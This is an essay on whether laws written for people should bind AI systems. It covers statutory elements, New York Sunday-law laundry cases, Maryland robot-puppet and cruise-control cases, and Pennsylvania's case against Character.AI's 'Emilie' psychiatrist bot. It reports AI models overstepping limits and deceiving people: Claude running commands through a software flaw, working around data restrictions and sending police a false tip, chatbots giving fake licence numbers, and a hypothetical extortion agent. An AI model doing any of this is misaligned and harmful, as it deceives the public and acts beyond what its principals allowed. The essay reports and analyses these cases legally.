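# Whether Laws Restricting Human Conduct Should Bind AI Systems That Perform the Same Acts

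## The question and the legal ideas it depends on

Legislators write most prohibitions for people and the organisations they run. AI systems now perform many of the acts those prohibitions cover, such as offering medical advice, writing to strangers, filling in official forms and running commands on other people's computers. When a machine does something the law forbids a person to do, someone has to decide whether the existing law applies to the machine's act, whether it should, and who is responsible for the breach.

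Under the Pennsylvania provision in FindLaw's *Unauthorized practice of medicine and surgery*, "No person other than a medical doctor" may practise medicine, purport to practise it, or claim the authority to practise it by using a title such as "physician". A man who sets himself up as a psychiatrist without a licence therefore commits an offence. A chatbot that sends a patient the same advice in the same words does not, considered on its own, break the law, because it is not a "person". Justia's *Definitions* (2010) defines that word in Pennsylvania statutes to include corporations, partnerships, several other kinds of organisation, and natural persons (human beings), but does not list machines or software.

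The company that operates a chatbot is a "person" under the same definition, so it may have broken the law even if the chatbot has not. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) seeks a court order restraining Character Technologies, the firm behind the Character.AI chatbots.

A legal person is an entity that the law treats as having both rights and duties. Humans qualify, and so do companies, which can own a warehouse and owe compensation to a visitor injured there. An AI system can neither own property nor owe compensation. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, conclude that requiring AI systems to follow the law is meaningless for now, much as it would be for cows or rocks, because the law contains no duties for them to follow. The longer article on which their essay is based, *Law-Following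 AI* (2025), extends the point to companies and states, which the law controls by controlling the humans who act for them. That is slightly overstated, since a company pays a fine from its own account. But it is hard to think of a legal duty that does not rely at some point on a human who can understand it and change their behavior.

### The parts of a prohibition

Lawyers divide a prohibition into parts and check the facts against each one. The commentary that the Hawaii State Legislature publishes with its penal code lists conduct, attendant circumstances and results as the "elements" of an offence. A five-part list suits machines better: the addressee, the forbidden act, the circumstances, the required state of mind and the penalty. Any of these can presuppose a human being, and a statute may do so in some parts but not others.

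The Pennsylvania ban does not cover the chatbot itself because the chatbot is not one of the law's addressees. Laws differ in how broadly they define their addressees, even for similar professions in one state. Pennsylvania's acupuncture law, also on FindLaw, applies to "an individual", which the statutory definitions on Justia limit to a natural person. Read literally, the medical ban would cover a company whose chatbot posed as a doctor, while the acupuncture ban would not cover a company whose chatbot posed as an acupuncturist. A court might not read the law so literally, because the definitions do not apply where the context clearly indicates another meaning.

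The act can presuppose a human too. Many American states drew on the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute completed in 1962 as a template for criminal codes. Open Casebook's *Introduction to Element Analysis & Interpreting Statutes* reprints its definitions of an "act" as "a bodily movement whether voluntary or involuntary" and of "conduct" as an action or omission together with the state of mind that accompanies it. A chatbot has no body, so it cannot meet the first definition. Other statutes describe what is done without specifying how. Pennsylvania's definition of medicine covers the "healing art", meaning the science of diagnosing and treating disease "in any manner whatsoever", and a program that diagnoses a patient seems to fit those words as well as a doctor does.

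Circumstances are the surrounding facts that turn a permissible act into a forbidden one. For medicine, the main circumstance is the lack of a licence. Pennsylvania defines a physician as an "individual" who holds a licence, so no machine can obtain one, however well it performs. A human can comply with the ban by qualifying before practising, but a legislator who extended it to machines word for word would bar them from ever practising, a much stricter rule that may or may not be wanted.

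Some offences also require a result, such as a death. This element depends least on the actor being human, because a death is the same result whether a person or an AI system gave the fatal advice. The medical ban requires no result. Under the clause that the Pennsylvania Department of State quotes in its petition, the state need not show that unlicensed practice injured any particular person when it asks a court to stop it.

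The mental-state element is the part of an offence or civil wrong that requires intent, knowledge, recklessness or the like. Under the general rule in UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code*, nobody is guilty without having acted purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently with respect to each material element of the offence. A person engages in conduct or causes a result purposely if doing so is that person's "conscious object". Philosophers disagree about whether a computer program can have a conscious object, and a criminal court is a poor place to settle the question. Some prohibitions do not raise it. Pennsylvania's ban on practising medicine without a licence contains no word such as "knowingly", though courts sometimes read a mental-state requirement into a statute that lacks one. Under the state's acupuncture law, by contrast, the misdemeanour is "willfully violating" the act.

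The last legal idea is the penalty. For a first violation of the medical statute, FindLaw's *Penalties* lists a fine of up to $2,000, up to six months in prison, or both. For each later conviction, the fine is $5,000 to $20,000 and the prison term is six months to a year. A program has no money or liberty to lose. The drafters had already faced half of this problem with corporations, which cannot be imprisoned either, and the clause names "the responsible officer or employee" of a corporation alongside "any person". An injunction, a court order to stop doing something, avoids most of the difficulty as long as the court can find someone with the power to switch the system off.

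### Three situations that look alike

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals by taking actions itself, such as browsing, buying, sending messages or running code. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and a human employee has a principal in the same sense. *Law-Following AI* reserves "AI agent" for a system that can do anything a human expert can do in front of a computer, but the wider meaning is more useful in practice because a much less capable system can still send a threat or submit a false form.

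The word "agent" can be misleading, because marketing a product as an agent does not give it an agent's legal duties. In law, an agent owes the principal loyalty, and legal rules govern how the agent's dealings affect third parties. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) finds that computer scientists share lawyers' concern with incomplete instructions (how to make an agent do what the principal wants and no more) but have paid too little attention to loyalty and third parties.

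The first case is a human who uses a machine to break the law. *Law-Following AI* describes an imaginary gang of cybercriminals who instruct an AI agent to extort cryptocurrency. The agent sets up dozens of fake social media profiles, joins an online group of investors, and waits until a 16-year-old member posts a picture of his winnings. It then generates fake pornographic images of the boy and emails him a threat to send them to hundreds of his contacts unless he hands over ninety per cent of the money. Because the gang intended the extortion, they could be convicted without extending the law of extortion to machines, though police would still have to find them and prove what they asked for. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan accept that a user who intentionally or negligently commits a wrong by means of an AI system would generally still be liable for it.

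The case is different when a machine does the forbidden act and no human intended it. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, sent a local police department a homicide tip that said "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," though the model had seen no one. A person who knowingly invented such a tip would risk prosecution in many places. Here the outward act is complete, but no human had the state of mind the offence requires, and it is doubtful whether the model did.

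These two cases can be hard to tell apart. *Law-Following AI* points out that an AI agent might hide its lawbreaking from its own principal, who could then deny knowing about it. A principal who asks only for results, and takes care not to learn how the agent gets them, falls somewhere between the gang and Anthropic.

A legal safeguard can also disappear without being repealed when a machine takes over an act from the people the law was meant to bind. This can happen even if the machine works properly and nobody is hiding anything. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan give an extreme example, adapted from a dissent by Justice Sonia Sotomayor of the US Supreme Court, in which a president orders a military unit to assassinate a political rival. Human soldiers have a legal duty to refuse, and the threat of prosecution gives them a reason to do so. If AI agents fill the unit instead, the order is just as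 unlawful, but there are no soldiers with a duty to refuse it.

Replacing a human with a machine is less alarming when it removes the reason for a law. Limits on lorry drivers' hours exist largely because tired people crash, so it would be odd to require driving software to rest. Replacement therefore raises the question of whether a prohibition still serves its purpose when no human performs the act, and it should be kept separate from two other situations. When a human uses a machine as a tool, the existing prohibition usually works and the difficulty is proof. When nobody intended the act, the difficulty is the mental-state element. One medical chatbot could fall into any of the three categories, depending on whether its operator built it to pose as a doctor, failed to foresee that it would, or openly offered it in place of one.

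### Why a machine's act might call for a prohibition

Writers can give three reasons for extending a human prohibition to machines, and these reasons do not always support extending the same laws.

Under a harm-based justification, the law should forbid a machine's act because it injures or endangers someone, as the same act by a human does. A wrong dose of medicine can poison a patient whether a fake doctor or a chatbot recommended it.

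Under a symbolic justification, the law should forbid an act because of what doing or permitting it expresses. For example, a legislature might forbid machines from mutilating corpses, even though a corpse feels nothing, because it believes that allowing this would express contempt for the dead.

An indirect-duty justification for legally forbidding a machine's act is that the act makes the people who take part in it more likely to wrong other people. For example, if a chatbot joins its user in racial abuse every evening, the user may become more willing to abuse the neighbours.

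Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, distinguish two things it could mean for a law to "bind" an AI system. Designers can build the system to follow the rules that would apply to it if it were a human actor. Such a system would make no fraudulent claims when marketing a product, whether or not fraud law covers it, and a company could adopt this policy without new legislation. Alternatively, legislators can amend the law to place the duty on the system itself. The system would then be what *Law-Following AI* calls a legal actor, an entity with duties but not necessarily any rights.

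Human rules may not be the right ones to copy for AI systems. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that law developed by and for humans may be ineffective or inappropriate for AI agents with superhuman abilities, and that these agents may come to make and enforce law as well as be subject to it. A rule requiring a licence that no machine can hold is a small, current example of the same poor fit.

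Until recently, much of this was speculative. In May 2025, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan illustrated an AI agent at work with a demonstration in which OpenAI's Operator looked up a recipe and added the ingredients to an online grocery order. The user still had to log in and confirm the payment. By October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described how Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on data, in some cases on sites run by US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. But a person who did some of these things might well need legal advice, so an account of the law that doesn't cover them is already out of date.

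The decisions that follow come in a rough order, because each depends on the ones before it. A judge first has to decide from the text whether the statute already covers the machine, a question now arising under the licensing laws for doctors, lawyers and therapists. If the statute doesn't cover it, a legislator needs a reason to extend the law, and has to ask whether the harm depends on a human doing the act, whether the act is wrong for what it expresses, and whether the machine's doing it changes how people treat each other. All three considerations apply to chatbots that sexualise children or encourage suicide. Even with a sound reason, the legislator still has to decide whether the user, the company or the AI system should owe the duty. That choice determines whose intent or knowledge counts, so it has to be made before anyone can sensibly draft a rule that covers what machines do. Finally,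 the designer has to build an AI agent that complies with the rule and test whether it does.

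## Checking whether an existing statute already covers the machine

Long before AI agents existed, judges were deciding whether laws for people covered the work of machines. Their answers depended on the meaning of the verb in the statute, who or what its subject is, whether the offence requires a human to be present, and the purpose of the law. The clearest examples come from New York, where between 1958 and 1960 the authorities prosecuted coin-operated laundries under the state's Sunday laws.

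At these laundries, customers put coins in the washing machines and did their own washing, usually with nobody from the business on the premises. Gassman (1959), in *People v. Rubenstein*, traces Sunday laws from the Ten Commandments, through an edict of the Emperor Constantine in 321, to the American colonies. By the 1950s New York's Penal Law prohibited several kinds of activity on Sundays, including "all labor" except works of necessity and charity, "all trades, manufactures, agricultural or mechanical employments" except when necessary, and "all manner of public selling" of property except for listed goods. These prohibitions forbade activities without specifying who must not carry them on, so the courts had to work out who was doing so while the machines ran.

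### Selling, trading and labouring on a Sunday

The selling charge failed in *People v. Gwyer* (1958) because the Appellate Division, New York's intermediate appeal court, held that the ban on selling property covered tangible goods, whereas a laundry provides a service. The laundry also had a vending machine that sold tangible goods, soap and bleach. The court thought this made no difference because customers could buy them "independent of any participation by the defendant", but it did not explain why a seller has to participate in a sale.

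The courts found the ban on trades harder to apply. A district court had fined the owner of a launderette in Mineola, Long Island, ten dollars for opening on a Sunday in March 1958, when neither he nor any employee was there. Judge Cyril Brown of the county court reversed the conviction in *People v. Welt* (1958). The statute allowed necessary trades to "be performed" on Sunday, and Brown reasoned that the word "connotes the agency of a human being", so nobody can perform a trade without being present. This reasoning relies heavily on a verb that appears only in the exception, while the prohibition itself covers "all trades". Brown's better argument was that some states had banned opening a shop for business on Sunday, as distinct from working, and New York's legislature could have done the same.

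An employee who turned up was in a worse position than an owner who stayed away. On a Sunday in November 1958, a police officer found Rubenstein adjusting one of the twenty machines he serviced at a Brooklyn launderette. Ten were running. Rubenstein said he had come to do his own washing, though he lived about five miles away, had opened the store with his employer's key and had apparently turned on the lights. Gassman and one other judge convicted him of labor on Sunday, with the third judge dissenting. They distinguished Welt's case because nobody from the business had been present there. But the owner of the Brooklyn launderette was also absent that morning, and on Brown's reasoning could have kept the day's takings without committing the trade offence.

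In June 1959 the Appellate Division upheld the conviction of an owner who, like Welt, had left the premises open on Saturday night and stayed away. Justice Rabin, writing for three of the five judges in *People v. Kaplan* (1959), used a dictionary definition of a trade as "the business one practices". He reasoned that nobody would say the owner had no trade on weekdays if he stayed away then too, so the laundry was a trade "whenever and however operated". Two judges in this majority, Botein and Valente, had joined the decision in *Gwyer* six months earlier, which cleared a laundry owner of much the same conduct. The outcomes differed because the prosecutors had charged the two owners under different sections.

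Welt had stayed open. The sign outside the launderette read "open seven (7) days a week, 365 days a year", and in July 1959 the police charged him again. Judge Bernard Tomson of the New York District Court convicted him in the second *People v. Welt* (1959), calling the idea that the owner was a bystander at his own business "unrelated to reality". Tomson asked whose duty it was to provide a safe place for the customers, or to deal with a machine "suddenly gone berserk" and flooding the floor. If these duties were Welt's, then on his own theory he could obey the Sunday law only by neglecting them.

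The county court reversed this conviction too, and the Court of Appeals, the highest court in New York, affirmed the reversal. In *People v. Andob Corp.* (1960), which concerned an unattended launderette in Yonkers, Judge Frank McCullough read the affirmance as settling that such a place could lawfully run on Sunday if neither the owner nor an employee was there. He may have read too much into it, because the Court of Appeals gave no opinion, and it is impossible to tell whether it accepted Brown's argument about the verb or had some other reason. Later judges remained unsure. Among the opinions that cite *Kaplan*, *People v. Finkelstein* (1963) remarks that another bench would convict an owner for the same thing, and *People v. Abrahams* (1976) still treats a laundry as a forbidden trade even when its proprietor does no work on Sunday.

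### What a day of rest is for

Justice Breitel's dissent in *Kaplan* started from the purpose of the Sunday laws, defined in the Penal Law as protecting the "repose and religious liberty of the community". Both sides agreed that nothing at the laundry had disturbed anyone. Vending machines sold cigarettes, stamps and insurance every Sunday without objection, and landlords ran coin-operated washing machines for profit in apartment house basements. Breitel thought a conviction would mainly affect people in tenements and rooming houses who had no machine at home and probably no other day to wash their clothes. He added that no legislature had ever considered automatic laundries in the context of the Sunday laws.

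The majority replied that the legislature had declared the listed activities to be serious interruptions, so the state did not have to prove that any particular laundry interrupted anything. This is a fair reading of the text, but it assumes that an unattended laundry belonged on the list, which was the point in dispute.

A day-of-rest law can have several purposes, so looking to its purpose does not by itself settle whether it covers a machine. McCullough quotes an Ohio court's view that people need periods of rest from their ordinary pursuits for their moral and physical well-being. On this view, an unattended laundry is harmless, because the machines need no rest and the owner can rest at home. If the law is meant to keep the neighbourhood quiet, the answer depends on how much noise the customers make. If it is meant to stop all commerce that day, a machine that takes money defeats that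 purpose as much as a shopkeeper does.

German courts recently faced the same choice. The supermarket chain Tegut had opened dozens of small shops without sales staff, called teos, and kept them open on Sundays. *Shop Closing Laws in Germany* (Schmerkotte, 2025) explains that the federal law on shop hours was meant to protect retail workers, and that these shops had none on duty. Hesse's administrative court closed them on Sundays anyway. *Germany closes an unmanned shop on Sunday* (Kruijsse-Brugge, 2024) reports that the court did so because the protection of Sunday concerns more than employees. The rule therefore applied whether humans or robots staffed the shop, according to The Logic's *German robots need Sundays off too, court rules*, which notes that Sunday rest has been in the German constitution since 1919. A critic interviewed by Fortune (2024) questioned the court's effort to protect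 Sunday as a concept instead of protecting workers, but a constitution that protects the day itself gives a court some reason to do so.

A court in Zurich reached a similar result without having to decide what Sunday is for. IamExpat's *Zurich court bars fully automated store from opening on Sundays* describes how the judges looked for the human work that remained. Security staff might have to deal with a spillage, much like Tomson's flooded floor, and reheating the bread delivered to the shop also counted as work. A test of human presence can cover many automated businesses because few run entirely without people, but it will cover fewer as machines take over tasks such as cleaning up spills.

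### Performing, possessing and driving

*Robots in American Law* (Calo, 2016) covers half a century of American case law involving robots and picks out nine case studies. In many of the hundreds of cases behind them, Calo explains in *What the Past of Robotics Law Says About Its Future*, the robot was incidental. For instance, a cameraman's injury from a malfunctioning robotic lawnmower on a film set raised much the same legal issue as an injury from a falling stage light. In the more interesting cases, the outcome depended on whether a word normally used for people or other living things could apply to a machine.

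Maryland allowed counties to tax the sale of food at places "where there is furnished a performance", and the state's tax authority tried to apply the tax to restaurants where life-sized mechanical puppets sang and danced. The Maryland Court of Special Appeals rejected this in *Comptroller of Treasury v. Family Entertainment Centers of Essex, Inc.* (1987). It accepted that a pre-programmed robot can "perform a menial task", but held that it cannot perform a piece of music any more than a jukebox can. Brown had read "perform" as requiring a human even for running a laundry. In Maryland, having human musicians was not enough either, since earlier decisions had held that an organist and a seven-piece band playing in the background at political cocktail parties had not given a performance.

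The Maryland court gave two reasons for its decision: the puppets left no room for spontaneous flaws, and nobody needed skill to control them. Both applied, so the court did not have to choose between them. A puppet run by a current language model could improvise its lines and botch a joke, so only the second reason would still apply. A court considering that puppet would have to decide which reason determines whether something is a performance.

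A simpler case in Calo's survey, *Marx v. United States* (1958), concerned customs duty. An importer of clockwork walking robots wanted to pay the 35 per cent duty on metal toys that were figures of "animate objects", instead of the 50 per cent that the customs collector had charged. The importer's lawyer argued that a robot is "a synthetic man". Chief Judge Oliver consulted two dictionaries and held that a robot is not a living thing, so a model of one is not a model of an animate object. *Lewis Galoob Co. v. United States* later applied this reasoning to a robot toy with a human face. Both cases depended on the meaning of a noun, so they give little help with statutes about what someone does.

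The verb "possess" proved much easier to extend. *Robots as Legal Metaphors* (Calo, 2016) discusses a 1989 dispute over the wreck of the *S.S. Central America*, in which a salvage team had to show exclusive custody, control and possession of a ship that lay too deep for divers. The team had filmed and handled the wreck with a remotely operated submarine, which the court held was the functional equivalent of visiting it in person. Possession is largely a matter of control, which people can exercise from a distance.

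These disputes concerned taxes, duties and property. Nobody risked a conviction, so the judges could read the words broadly or narrowly without worrying whether a defendant had been warned. *State v. Packin* (1969), from the appellate division of New Jersey's Superior Court, is closer to the laundry cases because it concerned an offence. Police caught Packin doing 69 miles an hour in a 50-mile zone. He said that he had set his newly repaired cruise control to 50, that the car "took off" while he wasn't looking at the speedometer, and that he was not "driving" because the device controlled the speed.

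The court held that a motorist who entrusts a car to an automatic device is still driving it. It said that public safety required drivers not to escape their obligations "by delegating a task" to a machine, and that the offence did not require an intention to speed. Packin relied on a Minnesota case, *State v. Kremer*, in which a driver's brakes failed without warning as he approached a flashing traffic signal. The New Jersey judges distinguished that case because Kremer had no chance to correct the fault, whereas Packin could have done so by touching the brake.

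Drivers' liability for speeding under cruise control now seems settled enough that they might not dispute it. The Goulburn Post's *Motorist 'cruises' into highway speeding offence* reports that New South Wales police accused a motorist of driving at 138 kilometres an hour in December 2020. He told the magistrate that he had put the cruise control on and had not realised his speed, but he pleaded guilty.

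Packin's judges might well have convicted Welt, because he too had delegated to machines a task he would otherwise have done himself. The important difference is that Packin was in the car with his foot near the brake. A laundry owner at home cannot stop a machine that has gone wrong, though he can lock the door on Saturday night. Packin also still had to steer while using cruise control, so his case is weak authority for a driverless car.

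### How judges picture a robot

Calo also looked at how judges use the word "robot" when no robot is involved. He searched the headnotes of reported cases, which are lawyers' summaries of a court's reasoning, and found that judges consistently treat a robot as a machine that resembles a person but has no discretion. In *Frye v. Baskin* (1950), for example, a boy teaching a girl to drive his father's Jeep told her to turn one way and then the other, and she crashed. The court said she had controlled the car as if she were a robot, so any negligence was the boy's.

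Figures of speech are weak evidence of how a judge would treat an actual machine, but judges have described actual machines in the same way. Chief Judge Oliver called a robot "a mere automaton", and the Maryland court thought the puppets incapable of a spontaneous mistake. Calo accepts that this description was fairly accurate for the robots that had come before the courts. He objects that it was going out of date, because newer systems show what he calls emergent behavior, which means they solve or create problems in ways their programmers never envisioned. In one of his examples, a program on Twitter posted a message that appeared to threaten a fashion show in Amsterdam, and the police investigated. Neither the program's developer nor its operator had intended or expected the message.

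Current AI agents do more than carry out instructions that a programmer wrote. When Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a false homicide tip, nobody had programmed it to do so, and nobody could have found the text of the tip by reading its code beforehand. Calo calls such behavior "emergent" rather than "autonomous" because he thinks "autonomous" suggests an intention that robots lack. Whether or not AI agents have intentions, they choose among ways of doing a task, which a washing machine does not.

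This picture matters less for some statutes than for others. Rabin's reading of "trade" did not depend on what the machines were like, so an AI agent that ran a shop on Sunday would also be part of its owner's trade. Packin said his cruise control had departed from its setting, and he was still liable. The picture matters more where a court treats the machine as an extension of its operator. The salvage team possessed the wreck because the submarine did what its operators told it to do. When an AI agent picks its own means, the operator may have asked for the result without choosing, or even imagining, the act. Calo worries that judges will look for a human to blame anyway. He cites an air crash in which a court held the airline liable for loading the plane improperly, although he considered the autopilot the more obvious cause.

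The laundry cases also need some care as precedents, because the washing machines did so little. Customers loaded the machines, paid and took their clothes home. An AI agent that advertises for customers, answers their questions and agrees a price does most of what used to make up the trade. On Brown's reading of "perform", a business would become less subject to the Sunday law as its machines took over more of the work. That result is hard to defend unless the law exists only to give workers a day off.

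### Literal and purposive reading

A court can read a statute literally, applying the ordinary meaning of its words even if the result seems pointless. It can also read the statute purposively, by identifying the problem the legislature was trying to solve and preferring the meaning that solves it.

The main argument for reading criminal statutes literally is fair notice, the principle that people should be able to find out what is forbidden before they do it. Welt's experience shows what can happen otherwise. In July 1958 a county court told him that opening an unattended launderette on Sunday was not an offence, but in September 1959 a lower court in the same county convicted him of it.

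The other argument is that changing the law is the legislature's job. In *People v. Kupprat* (1959), the New York Court of Appeals considered the case of a man who had sold two gravestones on a Sunday from his office near a cemetery. In a passage quoted in the second *Welt* trial, the court accepted that such sales did not seriously interrupt anyone's rest, and that many families might well be able to buy a gravestone only on Sundays, when they visited the graves. It still held that the ban on Sunday sales applied, because gravestones were not among the exceptions, and said that arguments for change should go to the legislature.

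Legislatures sometimes respond by changing the law. The Hesse court closed the automated shops on Sundays in December 2023, and the state amended its law the following August to let them open around the clock, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Automated Mini-Markets Could Upend Germany's Store Closure Laws* (2024). Brandenburg followed much later to keep rural areas supplied, as ntv's *Landtag macht Weg frei für automatisierte Mini-Supermärkte* (2026) reports. A legislature can also make finer distinctions than a court that must decide whether a word applies. Bavaria lets automated shops open all day on Sundays but allows cities to restrict them. Regensburg lets them open only from eight to four, and ntv's *Gericht* (2026) describes a court ruling that upheld such limits.

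Literal reading gives less certain results than its supporters suggest. Tomson quoted the instruction in *Kupprat* to "read statutes as they are written" when he convicted Welt, and McCullough quoted the same sentence when he acquitted the company in Yonkers. Neither misused it, because it does not help a judge decide what "trade" means when the trader is absent. Literal reading can also make guilt depend on details that nobody would choose as the test, such as which section the prosecutor picked or who switched on the lights.

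Purposive reading avoids some of these absurdities, and it does not consistently favour defendants or prosecutors. Breitel used it to let the laundry owner go, the judges in *Packin* used it to keep a driver subject to the law, and the Hesse court used it to extend Sunday protection to shops without workers. Its weakness is that the judge has to choose the purpose, and a defendant cannot know in advance which judge he will get. A judge who thinks Sunday laws exist to give workers rest will acquit Kaplan, while one who thinks they exist to keep commerce out of the day will convict him on the same words and facts.

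Courts usually don't need to read "person" to include software, because a company is already a person under many statutes. The defendant in Yonkers was a corporation with nobody at the laundry, and no court in any of these cases treated the machine as the offender. A purposive court might still reason that a legislature that wrote "no person" chose the widest term it could think of and would have included software if it had foreseen it. That may be right, but a court that convicted a program would have no one to fine or imprison.

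The gap arises when a court reads both the subject and the verb narrowly. If only a "person" can commit the offence, the software is outside the law. If the verb requires a human to do the act in person, as Brown thought "perform" did, the company that runs the software is outside it too. A judge can close the gap by reading the verb as Rabin read "trade" or as the New Jersey court read "driving", so that people and companies count as doing what they set their machines to do. This reading does not change the meaning of "person", and defendants have reasonable notice when they have plainly put the machine to that use. It does not cover an act that nobody set the machine to do.

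How broadly a judge should read a statute also depends on what the state is asking for. A conviction punishes someone for past conduct, so a real doubt about what the statute's verb covers should favour the defendant. Reading the statute for its purpose does less harm when the state asks for an order to stop, because the operator learns what the law requires in time to comply and isn't punished for what it has already done. Pennsylvania is seeking such an order against the company behind Character.AI under the state's licensing law for doctors.

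## Applying licensing laws to chatbots that give medical, legal or therapeutic advice

A licensing law usually contains several prohibitions, and a chatbot can breach one without breaching the others. Pennsylvania's statute, for example, requires a licence to practise medicine, offer to practise it, use a doctor's title, or claim in any other way to be authorised to practise.

Whether someone is practising a licensed profession depends on what they do, so a chatbot might practise one without mentioning a qualification. But medical textbooks also name illnesses and recommend drugs, and nobody prosecutes their publishers for unlicensed practice. It is hard to decide when general information becomes advice to a particular patient, and chatbots make this harder because they fit every answer to the person asking.

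Licensing laws are easier to apply to a chatbot that claims to hold a licence than to one that merely practises without one. The claim is false however good the advice is, and the state can prove it with a transcript and a copy of the register of licence holders. An offer to practise falls between the two, and the charge fits a company well because businesses routinely make offers through machines. The distinction matters because a better chatbot weakens the case against letting it practise but does not excuse a false claim to be a doctor.

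### Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI

Pennsylvania built its case mainly on a chatbot's claims to be a licensed doctor. According to the petition, an investigator for the Pennsylvania Department of State opened a free Character.AI account in Harrisburg, searched for "psychiatry" and picked a character called Emilie, which the site described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He said he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. The character mentioned depression and asked if he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess if medication might help, it answered that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It claimed a degree from Imperial College London, seven years in practice and a British registration. It also said it was licensed in Pennsylvania and gave him an invalid licence number. By mid-April 2026, the platform had recorded about 45,500 user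 interactions with Emilie.

The petition names only Character Technologies as the unlicensed practitioner. This is consistent with the statute's phrase "any person", which a state press release republished by Glenside Local paraphrases as "any individual or entity".

The company's link to the conversation is less clear. One paragraph of the petition accuses the company of practising medicine "by allowing" a character to talk to the public while posing as a doctor, and a later one accuses it of doing so "through the use of" its AI system. These accusations differ because a landlord who lets a room to a fake doctor is not practising medicine, while a clinic that employs one arguably is. A court could ignore the difference if it read "practise" as Justice Rabin read "trade" in the laundry case, because it would then treat the conversations as part of the company's business. But the law firm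 Dechert notes that a user created Emilie. So a user chose the profession, the company's model made up the licence number, and the company ran the service.

This division of labour would matter if the company invoked Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. A commentator interviewed by TechTarget predicts that the company will, and Newsday reports that the case could help settle whether the law protects chatbots at all. Section 230 might be a good defence against a complaint about Emilie's description, which the character's creator presumably wrote, but it is much weaker against a complaint about the licence number, because no user posted it.

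The company's public defence is that its characters are fictional. In *A state task force is hunting for misleading AI chatbots* (White, 2026), a spokesperson says the site already carried disclaimers telling users to treat the characters as fiction. As Dechert summarises the legal argument, a user who has been told this cannot reasonably claim to have relied on what a character said. That would be a good defence against a patient suing for compensation, but Pennsylvania does not have to show that anyone relied on Emilie or was harmed.

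The company could use the disclaimers better by arguing that a fictional doctor does not claim to be a doctor. An actor who says on stage that he is a physician does not break the licensing law. But actors do not usually ask audience members about their moods and suggest that they are depressed. The investigator described his own symptoms and asked about a licence in his own state, and little besides the disclaimer indicated that the answers were fictional.

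The petition asks for an order to cease and desist from the unlawful practice of medicine, and the statute requires the court to stop an offender from practising "unless and until he has been duly licensed". No company can obtain a doctor's licence, so the order would be permanent. It is unclear whether the company would only have to prevent characters from claiming licences or would have to stop them discussing symptoms altogether. The narrower order fits the evidence better, because the petition's specific allegations of unlawful practice concern a title and a licence number.

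A ruling may never come, because Character.AI has filed for bankruptcy. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told users in October that it had filed to sell itself, expected to complete the process by early December, and would wind the platform down if no workable bid appeared. Bankruptcy halts most lawsuits against a company, but federal law exempts those brought by governments enforcing their regulatory powers.

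Even if Pennsylvania wins, an order against Character Technologies might do little about the characters once another company owns them. A coalition of states has tried to address this in the bankruptcy court. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the coalition's notice of 14 October cites the Pennsylvania action and lists conditions for any buyer, including the removal of characters that present themselves as doctors, therapists or attorneys. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) says 40 attorneys general backed the notice.

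### Other chatbots that claim to be doctors

Character.AI was not unusual. For *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* (White, 2026), a reporter at the news organisation Spotlight PA repeated the state's investigation on other companion and role-playing sites. The reporter chose a ready-made doctor or typed in a description to create one, then listed some symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Bots on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers when asked. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed in the same test.

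Some of the five results are more serious than others. Talkie offered a ready-made "Dr. Jenna", with more than 37,000 "connectors", who claimed five years in practice and gave the licence number "12345". Replika's character at first said that it could not give medical advice and recommended a healthcare provider, and it gave a false number only after the reporter told it that it was a doctor. A user who tells a program to play a doctor has less reason to complain when it does so. Kindroid made roughly this point in its reply, saying that its model invents a licence number just as it would invent a patient's history, and cannot consult the state's register.

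That explains how the number came about, but a human impostor who makes up a number hasn't consulted the register either. The reply is more persuasive about who is deceived. A user who wrote the character knows it is invented, but someone who finds Dr. Jenna through a search may not.

If ChatGPT does not claim to have a licence, a plaintiff suing under licensing law has to argue that its advice amounts to practising medicine. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports a suit that now makes this argument, alleging that the chatbot violated California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes another claimant, who says that ChatGPT's dangerous advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.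 His complaint is about the harm the advice caused, and a doctor's licence would not have made that advice safer.

### Software that practises law

Courts have had longer to consider when software is practising law than when it is practising therapy, because programs could draft simple wills long before they could discuss a user's depression. In the 1990s Parsons Technology sold *Quicken Family Lawyer*, a program that asked users questions and produced wills, leases and other documents based on their answers. A Texas committee that polices unlicensed legal practice sued, and in January 1999 a federal court ruled for the committee.

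The Texas statute defined legal practice to include any service requiring legal skill or knowledge, such as preparing a will. Parsons argued that practising law required some personal relationship with a client, and that the First Amendment protected its program as it would a book. The judge rejected both arguments. The program helped users choose a form and adapted its contents, whereas a book of blank forms leaves the reader to choose and complete one. The judge ruled against Parsons even though the program warned users that it could not provide information for their exact situation.

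The Texas legislature reversed the result within months by amending the definition of legal practice to exclude producing or selling software, books or forms that state clearly and conspicuously that they are no substitute for an attorney's advice. The appeal court then set the ruling aside. New York's Senate has since taken the opposite approach to disclaimers. Dechert reports that the Senate passed a bill in May 2026 that would prevent chatbot operators from escaping liability by telling consumers that they are talking to a machine. The bill, which was awaiting action in the Assembly at the time of the report, would allow civil penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

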